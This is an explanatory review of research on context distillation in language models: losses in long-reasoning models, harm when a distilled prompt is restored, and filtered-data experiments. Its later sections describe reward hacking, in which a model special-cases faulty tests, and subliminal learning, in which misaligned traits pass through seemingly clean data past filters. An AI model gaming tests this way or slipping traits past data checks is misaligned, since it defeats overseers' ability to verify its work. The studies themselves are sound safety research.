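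Most of these tests used only 30 problems, and three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. The teacher also had no special prompt, and one that pointed out the error might produce better feedback. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* reports gains even from problems that both teacher and student got wrong, so training on such problems isn't necessarily harmful.

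### Losses in models that reason at length

Several groups developed similar methods around the same time as Ye and colleagues. Many of these methods give the teacher a different context for each question, such as a worked solution to it, instead of the same system prompt or notes for every question. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that this can harm models that write long chains of thought. All five models they trained with full solutions in the teacher's prompt became less accurate on competition mathematics.

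Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy dropped the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%. Learning from a larger model that saw only the problem raised its accuracy to 39.2%, but when the larger model also saw the solution, accuracy fell to 35.0%. The extra context therefore hurt even with a stronger teacher. Giving the teacher only the final answer hurt accuracy less than giving it the full solution.

The trained models did as well as before or better when limited to 4,000–8,000 tokens, and fell behind mainly when allowed more than 30,000. Kaur and colleagues think this is because a teacher given the solution has little need to stop and check. In one example, the teacher gave very low probability to "but" at a point where the student was reconsidering, although the student went on to reach the right answer. After Qwen3-1.7B learned from the larger model given solutions, its use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 times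 per 1,000 tokens. Kaur and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish what caused the loss of accuracy.

Turning off the chain of thought during training avoided the loss. Qwen3-4B, tested with its chain of thought on, scored 59.1% before training, 59.0% after training with the chain of thought off and 53.2% after training with it on. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), by a team that overlaps with Kaur and colleagues, reports drops of 8 to 11 points after training the same model with its chain of thought on.

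Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, confirmed the pattern in Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B. The same solutions helped when the students trained on short, direct answers but hurt when they trained on long reasoning. However, the teacher discouraged words like "wait" in both cases, even though accuracy rose in the first. Reducing this discouragement also barely changed how often the students used those words, so less checking is not enough to explain the harm.

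Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the solutions contributed when training worked. Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.1 points when the teacher was given polished solutions and 1.8 when it was given none. The teacher without solutions still had an advantage over the student because it ran in reasoning mode, while the student answered directly.

Ye and colleagues' mathematics students did reason at length, yet they improved. One possible reason is that their notes held general advice from other problems, so the teacher still had to work out each new problem. Ye and colleagues also trained on answers of up to 16,384 tokens, four times Kaur and colleagues' limit. No experiment has separated the effects of these two differences.

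### Extension to image generation

*Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) applied the method to a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in steps. A language-model agent rewrote each user's request into a better prompt, checked the resulting image and tried again if necessary. The teacher, a running average of the student's weights, then received the request and the agent's best prompt, while the student received only the request. As the student generated an image, training reduced the squared difference between the two models' predictions at each step.

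The student's average score on four tests rose from 60.52 to 65.09. The original model scored 81.83 with the full agent, so distillation recovered about 21% of the agent's benefit. Distillation may be unable to recover much of the rest, because the agent also inspects images and chooses the best of several attempts.

Unlike Ye and colleagues, Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints using tasks separate from the final test. They also ran a control in which the teacher received a prompt written for a different request. The student trained from that teacher averaged only 61.05, so most of the gain in this case depended on the prompt's content.

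## What happens when the prompt is put back

Ye and colleagues tested their distilled models only without the prompt. But a prompt can easily return after training, for example when a developer leaves the old system prompt in an application or a user pastes in the same instructions. If a model has fully absorbed a prompt, supplying it again should not change its behavior. In *When Context Returns*, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University call this property context invariance and test for it in models distilled by Ye and colleagues' method.

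### Scoring each model twice

Wang and colleagues tried 14 combinations of model and task. Eight used system prompts for answering medical questions or detecting hateful and offensive text (the "safety" task). Four used notes on the games Sokoban and Frozen Lake, and two used general advice on solving math problems. The students had 1.7 to 8 billion weights. In the system-prompt tests, each student learned from a prompted copy of itself. In two of the game tests, Qwen3-4B taught the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Training lasted 100 updates, and the reported scores average the last three checkpoints.

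Each distilled model took the same test with and without the prompt. Context harm is the share of answers correct without the prompt that become wrong when the prompt is put back:

harm = P( wrong with the prompt | correct without it )

After distillation, Llama-3.1-8B answered 77.1% of the medical questions correctly without the prompt. It answered 68.8% correctly both with and without the prompt, and the other 8.3% correctly only without it. The harm, or the share of questions answered correctly without the prompt that the model got wrong with it, is therefore 8.3 / 77.1, or about 10.8%.

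The prompt also corrected some answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.0% with the prompt put back, so it answered 6.2% of the questions correctly only with the prompt. On a test of 500 questions, the prompt spoiled about 41 answers and fixed about 31. It changed the result on about one question in seven, but accuracy fell by only 2.1 points.

### When the prompt hurts, helps or makes little difference

Putting the prompt back made the model perform worse in eight of the 14 cases. It still helped in four, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model had not fully absorbed the prompt, and it made little difference in two.

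| Effect of the prompt | Task and student | No prompt | Prompt back | Context harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurts | Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1% | 75.0% | 10.8% |
| Hurts | Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% |
| Hurts | Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3% | 74.2% | 7.5% |
| Hurts | Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 7.4% |
| Hurts | Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 51.8% | 40.6% | 22.1% |
| Hurts | Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0% | 32.8% | 35.7% |
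| Hurts | Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 52.6% | 41.2% |
| Hurts | Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7% | 61.6% | 15.9% |
| Helps | Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9% | 63.8% | 11.8% |
| Helps | Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.8% | 77.5% | 4.8% |
| Helps | Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% |
| Helps | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 77.4% | 78.4% | 7.1% |
| Little difference | Medical, Qwen3-8B | 69.3% | 70.4% | 3.7% |
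| Little difference | Safety, Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 78.2% | 5.5% |

The evidence that restoring the prompt hurts performance is strongest for Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions and for the two Sokoban students. With the notes restored, Qwen3-1.7B lost some Sokoban games it had won without them and won no new ones. In the other three system-prompt cases where the prompt hurt, the net loss was between 5 and 11 questions out of about 500, which could be chance.

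Almost any change of wording would also cause some harm. Qwen3-8B's medical prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant", and it barely affected the original model, which scored 71.2% without it and 71.4% with it. Restoring this prompt after distillation still turned 3.7% of the correct answers wrong. Wang and colleagues don't report harm rates for the untrained models, so this case is the closest available control. Harm of 5% to 7% on the safety task is only slightly above that 3.7%.

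Random sampling also adds noise to the game and math figures, because even two runs without the prompt would have given different results on some items. On the system-prompt tasks, the models always chose the most probable next token, so only the prompt could change an answer. If Qwen3-4B's wins at Frozen Lake with and without the notes had been unrelated, the harm would have been 47.4%, not far above the measured 41.2%. The drop in its win rate from 63.8% to 52.6% is better evidence that the notes hurt.

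A model can perform worse with a prompt after distillation than it did before. With the notes, Qwen3-4B won 75.8% of Frozen Lake games before distillation and 52.6% after. Distillation also didn't improve its win rate without the notes, which went from 65.6% to 63.8%.

### How much of the prompt's benefit survived

The table gives the recovered share for each system-prompt test except those with Qwen3-8B, where the prompts originally added less than one point. The last column gives the shares from Ye and colleagues' earlier study of the same tasks.

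| Task and model | Original, no prompt | Original, prompted | Distilled, no prompt | Recovered share | Share in the earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | 79.2% | 77.1% | 84% | 218% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 112% | 241% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4% | 61.4% | 58.9% | 75% | 256% |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1% | 77.5% | 75.3% | 35% | 193% |
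| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.8% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 98% | 135% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 75.7% | 73.3% | 73% | 250% |

In the earlier study, all six students did better than their prompted teachers. Here only one did, although Wang and colleagues built on Ye and colleagues' code and used the same prompts for the Llama models. (The Qwen2.5-7B prompts were different.)

Most of the disagreement comes from the original models' scores. On medical questions, the distilled Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.7% in the earlier study and 77.1% in the later one. But the prompt had raised the original model's score by only 3.8 points in the earlier study, compared with 13.4 in the later one, so the recovered shares were 218% and 84%.

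The largest difference is in the safety score of the original Llama-3.2-3B without a prompt, which was 30.7% in the earlier study and 60.8% in the later one. This supports the suspicion that many of the model's answers in the earlier study were missing or badly formatted, since the same model's ability to recognize hate speech can't have doubled between studies. Small choices in the test setup may matter here. For instance, when Wang and colleagues removed a system prompt, they kept the markers around it with nothing between them.

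Ye and colleagues used their best checkpoints, which also favored the earlier students. A claim that distillation is complete, or better than complete, therefore depends heavily on how the researchers ran the original model and when they stopped training. The 35% for Llama-3.1-8B is especially uncertain because the prompt originally added only 3.4 points.

The share of the prompt's benefit that a model recovers also doesn't predict what happens when the prompt is put back. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 112% of the benefit on medical questions, yet restoring the prompt lowered its score by 9.5 points. On the safety task it recovered 98%, and restoring the prompt raised its score by 3.7 points. Incomplete absorption doesn't easily explain that gain, because there was almost nothing left to recover.

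### Why the loss permits this

The distillation loss doesn't measure the trained model's output when the prompt is present, so even perfect training leaves that behavior undetermined. In the earlier example, the courtesy prompt multiplied the odds of a polite answer by 36, from 0.25 to 9. After perfect distillation, the loss is zero and the odds are 9 without the prompt. If adding the prompt still multiplies the odds by 36, they become 324, and the model is polite 99.7% of the time. If the prompt has become redundant, the probability stays at 90%. If the prompt conflicts with what training changed, the probability could fall below 90%.

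*Prompt Baking* reports examples of the first case. When the researchers restored a prompt after distilling it, the prompt often had a stronger effect than it had on the original model. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, a Llama 3 model with worked examples both distilled into it and restored to its prompt scored 1.4 points above Meta's published score of 79.6% with the same examples.

The researchers also repeated the process, using the newly distilled model with its prompt restored as the next teacher. In the limiting case, the teacher changes after every training step. On instruction-following tasks, this version raised accuracy by 15–40% over the original prompted model. The procedure works only because the models are not context-invariant, meaning that restoring the prompt still changes their behavior. Otherwise, teacher and student would already match after the first round, and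 further rounds would have no effect.

*Prompt Baking* used off-policy training with the forward KL, while Wang and colleagues used on-policy training with the reverse KL. The models and tasks also differed, so it is unclear why restoring the prompt usually helped in one study and often hurt in the other.

An earlier version of Wang and colleagues' paper also reports answer lengths, which suggest the same kind of doubled effect. With the prompt back, answers became longer in seven of the eight system-prompt tests, by as much as 39.5% for Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions. Longer answers don't fully explain the errors, however, because the same model's answers on the safety task grew by 36.4% and its accuracy went up.

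Wang and colleagues also tested students of three sizes on the safety task, all with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The larger students had more context harm. They also wrote longer answers, averaging 97 tokens for the largest student and 80 for the smallest. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that small differences between the prompted and uncued outputs build up more in longer answers.

### A penalty that ties the two outputs together

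Wang and colleagues' remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a term to the loss:

L = L_distill + β · D_KL( p_θ(y | x) ‖ p_θ(y | C, x) )

L_distill is the usual on-policy loss, and the second term measures how far the student's output with the prompt C is from its output without it. The weight β was usually 0.5. The second term treats the output without the prompt as fixed, so the penalty directly changes only the output with the prompt. The penalty uses answers the student has already written and adds just one pass through the model to each training step.

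This penalty reverses context distillation by using the uncued model as the teacher and the prompted model as the student. *Prompt Baking* had proposed a similar method, called "negative prompting", to make a model less sensitive to harmful requests.

A small penalty guarantees a small change in behavior. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, for any kind of answer A,

| P(A | x) − P(A | C, x) | ≤ √( D_KL / 2 )

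If the divergence is 0.02 nats, restoring the prompt can change the probability of a polite answer, a refusal or a correct diagnosis by at most 10 percentage points. This divergence is the total over all the tokens in the answer. At 0.0002 nats per token, a 100-token answer reaches 0.02 nats, while a 400-token answer reaches 0.08, which raises the limit to 20 points. The same inequality applies to L_distill, which measures the divergence between the student without the prompt and the teacher with it. If both divergences are small, the student is close to the prompted teacher with or without the prompt. This guarantee holds only for inputs where both divergences are small, and training measures them only on the training inputs.

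The penalty reduced context harm in 12 of the 14 cases. These are some of the largest changes:

| Task and student | No prompt: without → with penalty | Prompt back: without → with penalty | Harm: without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8% → 74.7% | 65.3% → 75.3% | 15.7% → 1.6% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9% → 62.5% | 63.8% → 61.8% | 11.8% → 7.6% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 51.8% → 51.3% | 40.6% → 50.5% | 22.1% → 8.1% |
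| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0% → 52.6% | 32.8% → 53.6% | 35.7% → 2.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 63.8% → 69.5% | 52.6% → 65.4% | 41.2% → 19.7% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4% → 74.5% | 86.5% → 70.1% | 5.6% → 13.3% |

Scores without the prompt also rose in 12 cases, though often by less than a point, and fell by at most 0.5 in the other two. Wang and colleagues think keeping the two outputs consistent helps the model learn the task itself. In one test, where Llama-3.1-8B trained on medical questions, its accuracy on the safety task dropped substantially with ordinary distillation but much less with the penalty.

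The penalty also made the model's internal computations almost identical with and without the notes. Wang and colleagues fed Qwen3-4B the same Sokoban answers under both conditions and compared the numbers it computed at each layer. In the original model, these numbers diverged from the middle layers onward. Ordinary distillation narrowed the gap, and the penalty raised the similarity to at least about 0.997 at every layer, where 1 means that both sets point in exactly the same direction. The analysis covered only 16 game positions.

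Two simpler designs did worse in tests with Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. One trained the student to match the prompted teacher both with and without the prompt. Its accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% after ten updates, then slowly recovered. The other let the penalty also change the student's output without the prompt, and its results were close to those of ordinary distillation.

### When the penalty removes a useful effect

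Restoring the notes after ordinary distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's win rate at Frozen Lake to 86.5%, higher than its prompted teacher's 75.8%. Before training, the same student had won only 10.9% of games with the notes, so distillation had made it much better at using them. A penalty that pushed the student's behavior with the notes toward its weaker behavior without them lowered its win rate by 16.4 points with the notes and raised it by only 1.1 points without them.

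The penalty lowered the score with the prompt in four of the 14 cases, the same four in which the prompt had still helped. This doesn't matter to a developer who intends to remove the prompt permanently. For a developer who may restore it, the penalty is useful only if the prompt would otherwise do harm. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the penalty to how much the model has absorbed, but they haven't tested this.

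The pattern a model shows can also depend on when training stops. For the same Frozen Lake student, context harm reached about 70% after 20 to 30 updates of ordinary distillation, then fell to 5.6%. Stopping at the peak would have produced one of the worst results in the study instead of one of the mildest.

All of these results come from a single training run per configuration, on models with at most 8 billion parameters. The tests also put back the exact prompt used in training, so they don't show how a distilled model responds to a reworded version or to a new prompt that contradicts the original.

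### Equal scores, different models

A distilled model can match the prompted model's score without behaving the same way, as happened with Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions. The score may not even reflect the prompt's content. Hao and colleagues improved a student model's mathematics with irrelevant prompts, and also saw gains when the teacher's prompt contained wrong solutions to the problem.

Models trained with gradual withdrawal of the prompt get similar average scores with and without it, but their scores on particular kinds of task can differ. *SKILL0* (2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to do household tasks in a text simulation, with less and less written guidance as training went on. The final agent succeeded 87.9% of the time without the guidance and 86.3% with it. Restoring the guidance lowered its success at heating objects from 86.7% to 77.8% but raised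 it at cooling them from 78.7% to 82.8%. There were few tasks of each kind, so some of this variation may be noise.

Models can also differ in what they write on the way to a correct result. Liu, He and colleagues (*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, 2026) had two Qwen3.5 models solve household, shopping and visual puzzle tasks with a "skill", a set of written instructions, in the prompt. They then fine-tuned each model on its own successful attempts with the skill removed. The trained models referred to the missing instructions in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs, for instance by justifying a step with guidance that was not in their input. Their success rates were 3.8 to 8.0 points higher than those of models trained with the skill left in the prompt, so they would have looked strictly better on success rates alone.

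The same problem arose with Llama 2, where a safety preprompt led the model to cite its "programming rules". The prompted model can truthfully write "according to the guide", but the student has no guide when it repeats the phrase, so copying the prompted model more faithfully would not remove the error. Telling the teacher not to mention the skill raised the share of its household runs with such references from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because the teacher now cited that instruction in some of them.

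Liu and colleagues had more success by detecting these sentences in the training text and skipping them during training. Their detector looks for sentences that become much less probable when the skill is removed, and uses the model's internal representation of each one to tell references to the skill from ordinary plans. With the smaller model on the shopping task, this cut the share of runs with false references from 46.0% to 3.4% without lowering the success rate.

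## When the prompted behavior is filtered out of the training data

Liu and colleagues removed references to a missing prompt from their training text but kept the behavior that the prompt had produced. Other researchers instead generated responses under a prompt, discarded every response that showed the behavior it asked for, and trained the model on the rest without the prompt. In two experiments from 2025, the model still learned the behavior, which suggests that the prompt also influenced the remaining responses in less visible ways.

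### Honest answers from a prompt that encourages cheating

Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner studied reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a flawed test of its work without doing the task properly. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (August 2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but the faulty test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by special-casing it, for example by returning 20 for exactly those inputs.

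The researchers built and used their training set in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini solved the problems under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It did so 28% of the time.
2. For each problem, they generated ten responses, had a judge model identify the hacks, and kept one of the honest responses at random. After further checks by hand, they had 146 examples.
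3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

This is context distillation with a filter that removes the behavior the prompt requests. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on honest responses with the prompt left in place, which they call standard training. On new problems of the same kind, the model given standard training hacked less often than the original model. The distilled model hacked significantly more often than the original, although none of its training examples contained a hack.

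Azarbal and colleagues also trained models on hacks alone. Distillation on hacks had the strongest effect, so the filter weakened the transfer. They point out that distillation on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on hacks. But this is a weak benchmark, as a reader of the post objected, because a model trained with the prompt in place may learn to hack only when told to.

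### What the filter left in

The filter checked only the final code, but each response also contained a chain of thought. According to a judge model, 50% of the chains of thought mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% recognized that a test was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered adding a condition to get around the faulty test, then wrote a correct program. In another response, it planned to return the wrong number in some cases, but its code was correct. But when the researchers rated ten randomly chosen responses, they found two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

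Some invented numbers show how honest examples can increase hacking. Suppose that 60% of responses under the prompt reason about passing the tests, and that 40% of those end in a hack, compared with 10% of the others. The overall hack rate is then

0.6 · 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 28%

which matches the experiment. Discarding the hacks leaves equal numbers of the two kinds of response (0.6 · 0.6 and 0.4 · 0.9, both 0.36), so half of the training examples reason about the tests. Now suppose that without the prompt only 10% of responses reason this way, for a hack rate of 13%. If training raises that share to 50% and changes nothing else, the hack rate rises to 25%.

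Training on honest code also makes honest code more likely, which works against this effect. The reasoning may still change more than the code because, as in the courtesy example, training pushes less on what the model already does often. The uncued model writes honest code 87% of the time, so the push toward honest code is 0.13 (1 − 0.87). It reasons about the tests 10% of the time, so the push toward that reasoning is 0.9 (1 − 0.1).

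By the same calculation, training should reduce hacking in a model that already reasons about the tests most of the time. If 90% of its responses included such reasoning before training, its hack rate would be 37%, and training that lowered the share to 50% would reduce the hack rate to 25%.

Azarbal and colleagues found this pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on the responses from GPT-4o-mini. Distillation increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hack rates. In every model, distillation led to more hacking than standard training did. A developer learns more from the comparison with standard training, because the hack rate can fall even when removing the prompt has made the result worse.

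### Whether some hacks got through

A simpler explanation is that the judge model missed some hacks. Azarbal read many of the 146 examples and searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test". These checks found two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed, and the researchers removed them. Even a few such examples might matter, because *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that distillation data containing about 1% hacks can prime a model for reward hacking in later reinforcement learning. In this dataset, 1% would be one or two examples.

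A multiple-choice version of the experiment answers the objection better. In this version, the model reasoned about a problem and then chose between two finished programs, only one of which was special-cased, so the researchers could identify every hack without a judge. They had first seen the same effect in this version.

Another reader suggested that the filter had changed the mix of problems. If a model nearly always hacks on certain problems, discarding hacks removes those problems from the training set. Hacking is awkward on the remaining problems, so a response to them may do no more than talk about it. Drawing ten responses per problem reduces this bias. Even if the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, the chance of at least one honest response in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

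### Readable reasoning or hidden signals

The remaining explanations are that the student learned from the meaning of the reasoning it was trained on, or that it picked up statistical traces of the prompt that no reader would notice. Such traces usually affect the student only when it and the teacher share a base model, as the owl experiments described below showed. The results on other OpenAI models therefore suggest that at least part of the effect comes from the meaning of the reasoning. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where hidden traces may have added to it.

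The most direct test would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. If hacking still increased, readable reasoning could not be the whole cause. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable, but the post does not include it. She predicted that removing half of the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. If those guesses are right, GPT-4o-mini learned more than the other models did from something other than the mentions.

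Turner sees the result as support for a view he has held since 2022, that reward reinforces the computations that led to an answer as well as the answer itself. On this view, rewarding a model for honest code that it reached by thinking about cheating also makes it more likely to think about cheating. A comment on the post, *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, distinguishes the claim that the reasoning a model writes before its answer affects what it learns from the claim that the internal cause of that reasoning does. The commenter thinks the experiment tests only the first claim, because training favors whatever change most easily makes the written words more likely, and that change need not reinforce the computation that originally produced them.

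Removing the prompt strengthens this objection. During training, the student processes the responses without the prompt, so the updates act on the computations it runs then, not on those the prompt caused when the responses were written. Two identical responses would also produce identical updates, whatever had caused the model to write each one. The experiment is good evidence that filtering answers can leave harmful reasoning in the data, but weak evidence for the broader view of reward.

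The researchers confirmed the effect only in this programming task and its multiple-choice version, and they don't believe it explains the reward hacking seen in leading models. The effect depends on the direction of the contrast between prompts. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) reduced reward hacking by reversing that contrast.

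### Owls in the numbers

The reward-hacking data contained reasoning that a person could read and find suspicious. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used data made up only of numbers. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any response that did not match a strict format, which left only lists such as "285, 574, 384". They then fine-tuned the original model on these lists without the owl prompt. When asked about its favorite animal, the fine-tuned model named owls substantially more often than before. As a baseline, they also trained a control model on numbers generated without a system prompt.

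The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with teachers whose trait came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. In one such case, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. It wrote its reasoning on other problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on this reasoning gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. The researchers also transmitted misalignment through numbers, even after removing those with bad associations, such as 666.

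Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They could not reliably detect the teacher's traits in the data, either by reading many examples or by asking language models to classify them. Transfer also depended on the student model, which is further evidence that the signal is hidden. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a Qwen2.5 student. If the lists had referred to owls in some way, both students should have learned from them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could transmit preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

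### A theorem about shared starting points

Cloud and colleagues prove that if the student and teacher started from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, whatever inputs the training uses.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its tendency to write a certain number is a + b, and its tendency to name owls is b. The teacher was trained to name owls, which raised b to 1, so both tendencies are 1. The student trains only to match the teacher's tendency to write the number. Both weights affect that tendency equally, so training raises them equally and stops when each reaches 0.5. The student now matches the teacher on numbers, and its tendency to name owls has risen from 0 to 0.5.

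In a model with a different internal structure, the tendency to name owls might be a − b. Training on the same numbers would again bring both weights to 0.5, but that tendency would stay at 0.

More generally, let Δ be a small difference between the weights of the teacher and the student, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs being trained. With a squared-error loss, a step of size η changes the student's weights by η · JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is

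Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher at first, even if the training data has nothing to do with the trait. The result gives no minimum for how much of the trait transfers, and it covers only one small step, while real training takes many.

Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They trained a student to match only the teacher's outputs that don't stand for digits, using no images of digits. The student still learned to classify digits.

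The argument from weights doesn't directly cover the owl prompt, because a prompted teacher has the same weights as the student before training. Δ is therefore zero, and the two differ only in their inputs. To explain this case, we also need to know whether a change in weights can reproduce the prompt's effect.

### A prompt as one direction in the network

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such a change can reproduce much of the prompt's effect. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal ones, called activations, to change its behavior. Blank and colleagues computed one for each prompt:

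v = average over inputs x of [ h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

where h is the model's activations. They then repeated the experiment with cats and other traits. When they removed the vector from the prompted teacher as it wrote numbers, the student learned almost nothing of the trait. When they added the vector to an unprompted teacher, the student did acquire it.

Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. For students trained on ordinary numbers, the alignment was only about 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match. Undoing the shift in that one direction removed more than half of the student's trait-related behavior. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves part of the effect unexplained.

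Because the vector is averaged over many inputs, it captures only the effects the prompt has on all of them. A love of cats might affect activations in much the same way whether the user asks for numbers or a story. An instruction that matters only for certain requests would largely disappear from the average. Subliminal learning therefore probably passes on a general disposition but not the detailed contents of a safety policy or a document.

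Even simple preferences differed in how well they transferred. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that the vectors that worked best when added directly to a Qwen model also tended to produce the strongest subliminal learning (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor subliminal learning worked. The peacock vector worked, but the preference did not transfer after two passes through the data, though it did after ten.

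The vectors also help explain why the teacher and student need the same base model. Adding a model's own cat vector made it better at predicting numbers written by a cat-loving copy of itself. But when OLMo, another open model, was given its own vectors, it got worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Each vector changes the probabilities of numbers in ways specific to one network, so only a student with a similar network can reduce its loss by learning the same vector.

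Other work has looked for the signal in the data. Zur and colleagues proposed that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated numbers. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued without those numbers, and pointed instead to the places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that these "divergence tokens" are a small fraction of the data but supply most of the signal. This explanation is compatible with the steering vector account, since one covers where the information is in the data and the other covers what the student does with it.

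### How the training method changes the outcome

Subliminal learning depends on how the student is trained. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, whose "rank" limits how many independent directions each change in the weights can have. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the transfer was a side effect of LoRA.

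Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced part of that result to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate at every rank, and it was much too low for the lowest ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer generally fell as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank of 1 named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that could change all its weights.

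With 500,000 sequences, however, the rank made little difference, and training all the weights also produced strong transfer, so LoRA is not necessary. Repeating a small dataset had much less effect than adding new examples. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with limited freedom to change, or with too many examples to memorize, can fit them all only through a simple change, such as adopting the teacher's preference. They selected the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical result.

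Filtered data that transmits almost nothing under one training setup can transmit a strong preference under another, so a harmless test run doesn't guarantee that the same data will be harmless in a different setup.

### Data that looks clean

A strict filter can also miss readable traces. In phantom transfer, a variant introduced by Draganov and colleagues, the teacher is prompted to be fond of something, such as the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary requests. Software then removes answers that refer to the country, and a judge model that knows the target looks for subtler hints. Students acquired the preference even when their base model differed from the teacher's. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found faint signs of the preference in the remaining text, which people and language models could often identify. Transfer between different base models may therefore have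 a similar cause in phantom transfer and in the reward-hacking experiment, where the filters were designed to catch more obvious content and left some meaning in the text.

Cross-model transfer is an imperfect test for readable meaning in the data, because Feng and colleagues found that animal preferences transferred weakly between different base models through numbers alone.

The teacher doesn't even have to write the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues select examples from existing collections of paired answers, such as those on Stack Exchange. For a question p with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻, they compute

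w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

where π is the model's probability and s is a system prompt such as "You really love owls". The score is high when the prompt makes the model favor the preferred answer more than it otherwise would. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the love of owls. As in Anthropic's 2021 experiment, the prompt's influence enters the data only through the teacher's probabilities, where a search for offending words would not find it.

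### What the student acquires

A student that names owls has not necessarily learned to prefer them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used teachers that favored the animal, so they can't distinguish between learning the preference and merely becoming more likely to bring up the animal. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on numbers from a teacher with one trait affected a student's preferences for many other traits. The effects fell into clusters of related traits, and students sometimes developed a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. The shifts were broad early in training and became more specific later.

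The transfer can also depend on a prompt that is easy to overlook. When a developer supplies no system prompt, the software for Qwen2.5 inserts a default one, which introduces the model as Qwen and calls it a helpful assistant. Students in the usual experiments therefore train and take their tests with this prompt in place. Nief and colleagues varied the prompt at both stages, using numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. These are the shares of answers that mentioned wolves, for students with a LoRA rank of 32:

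| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
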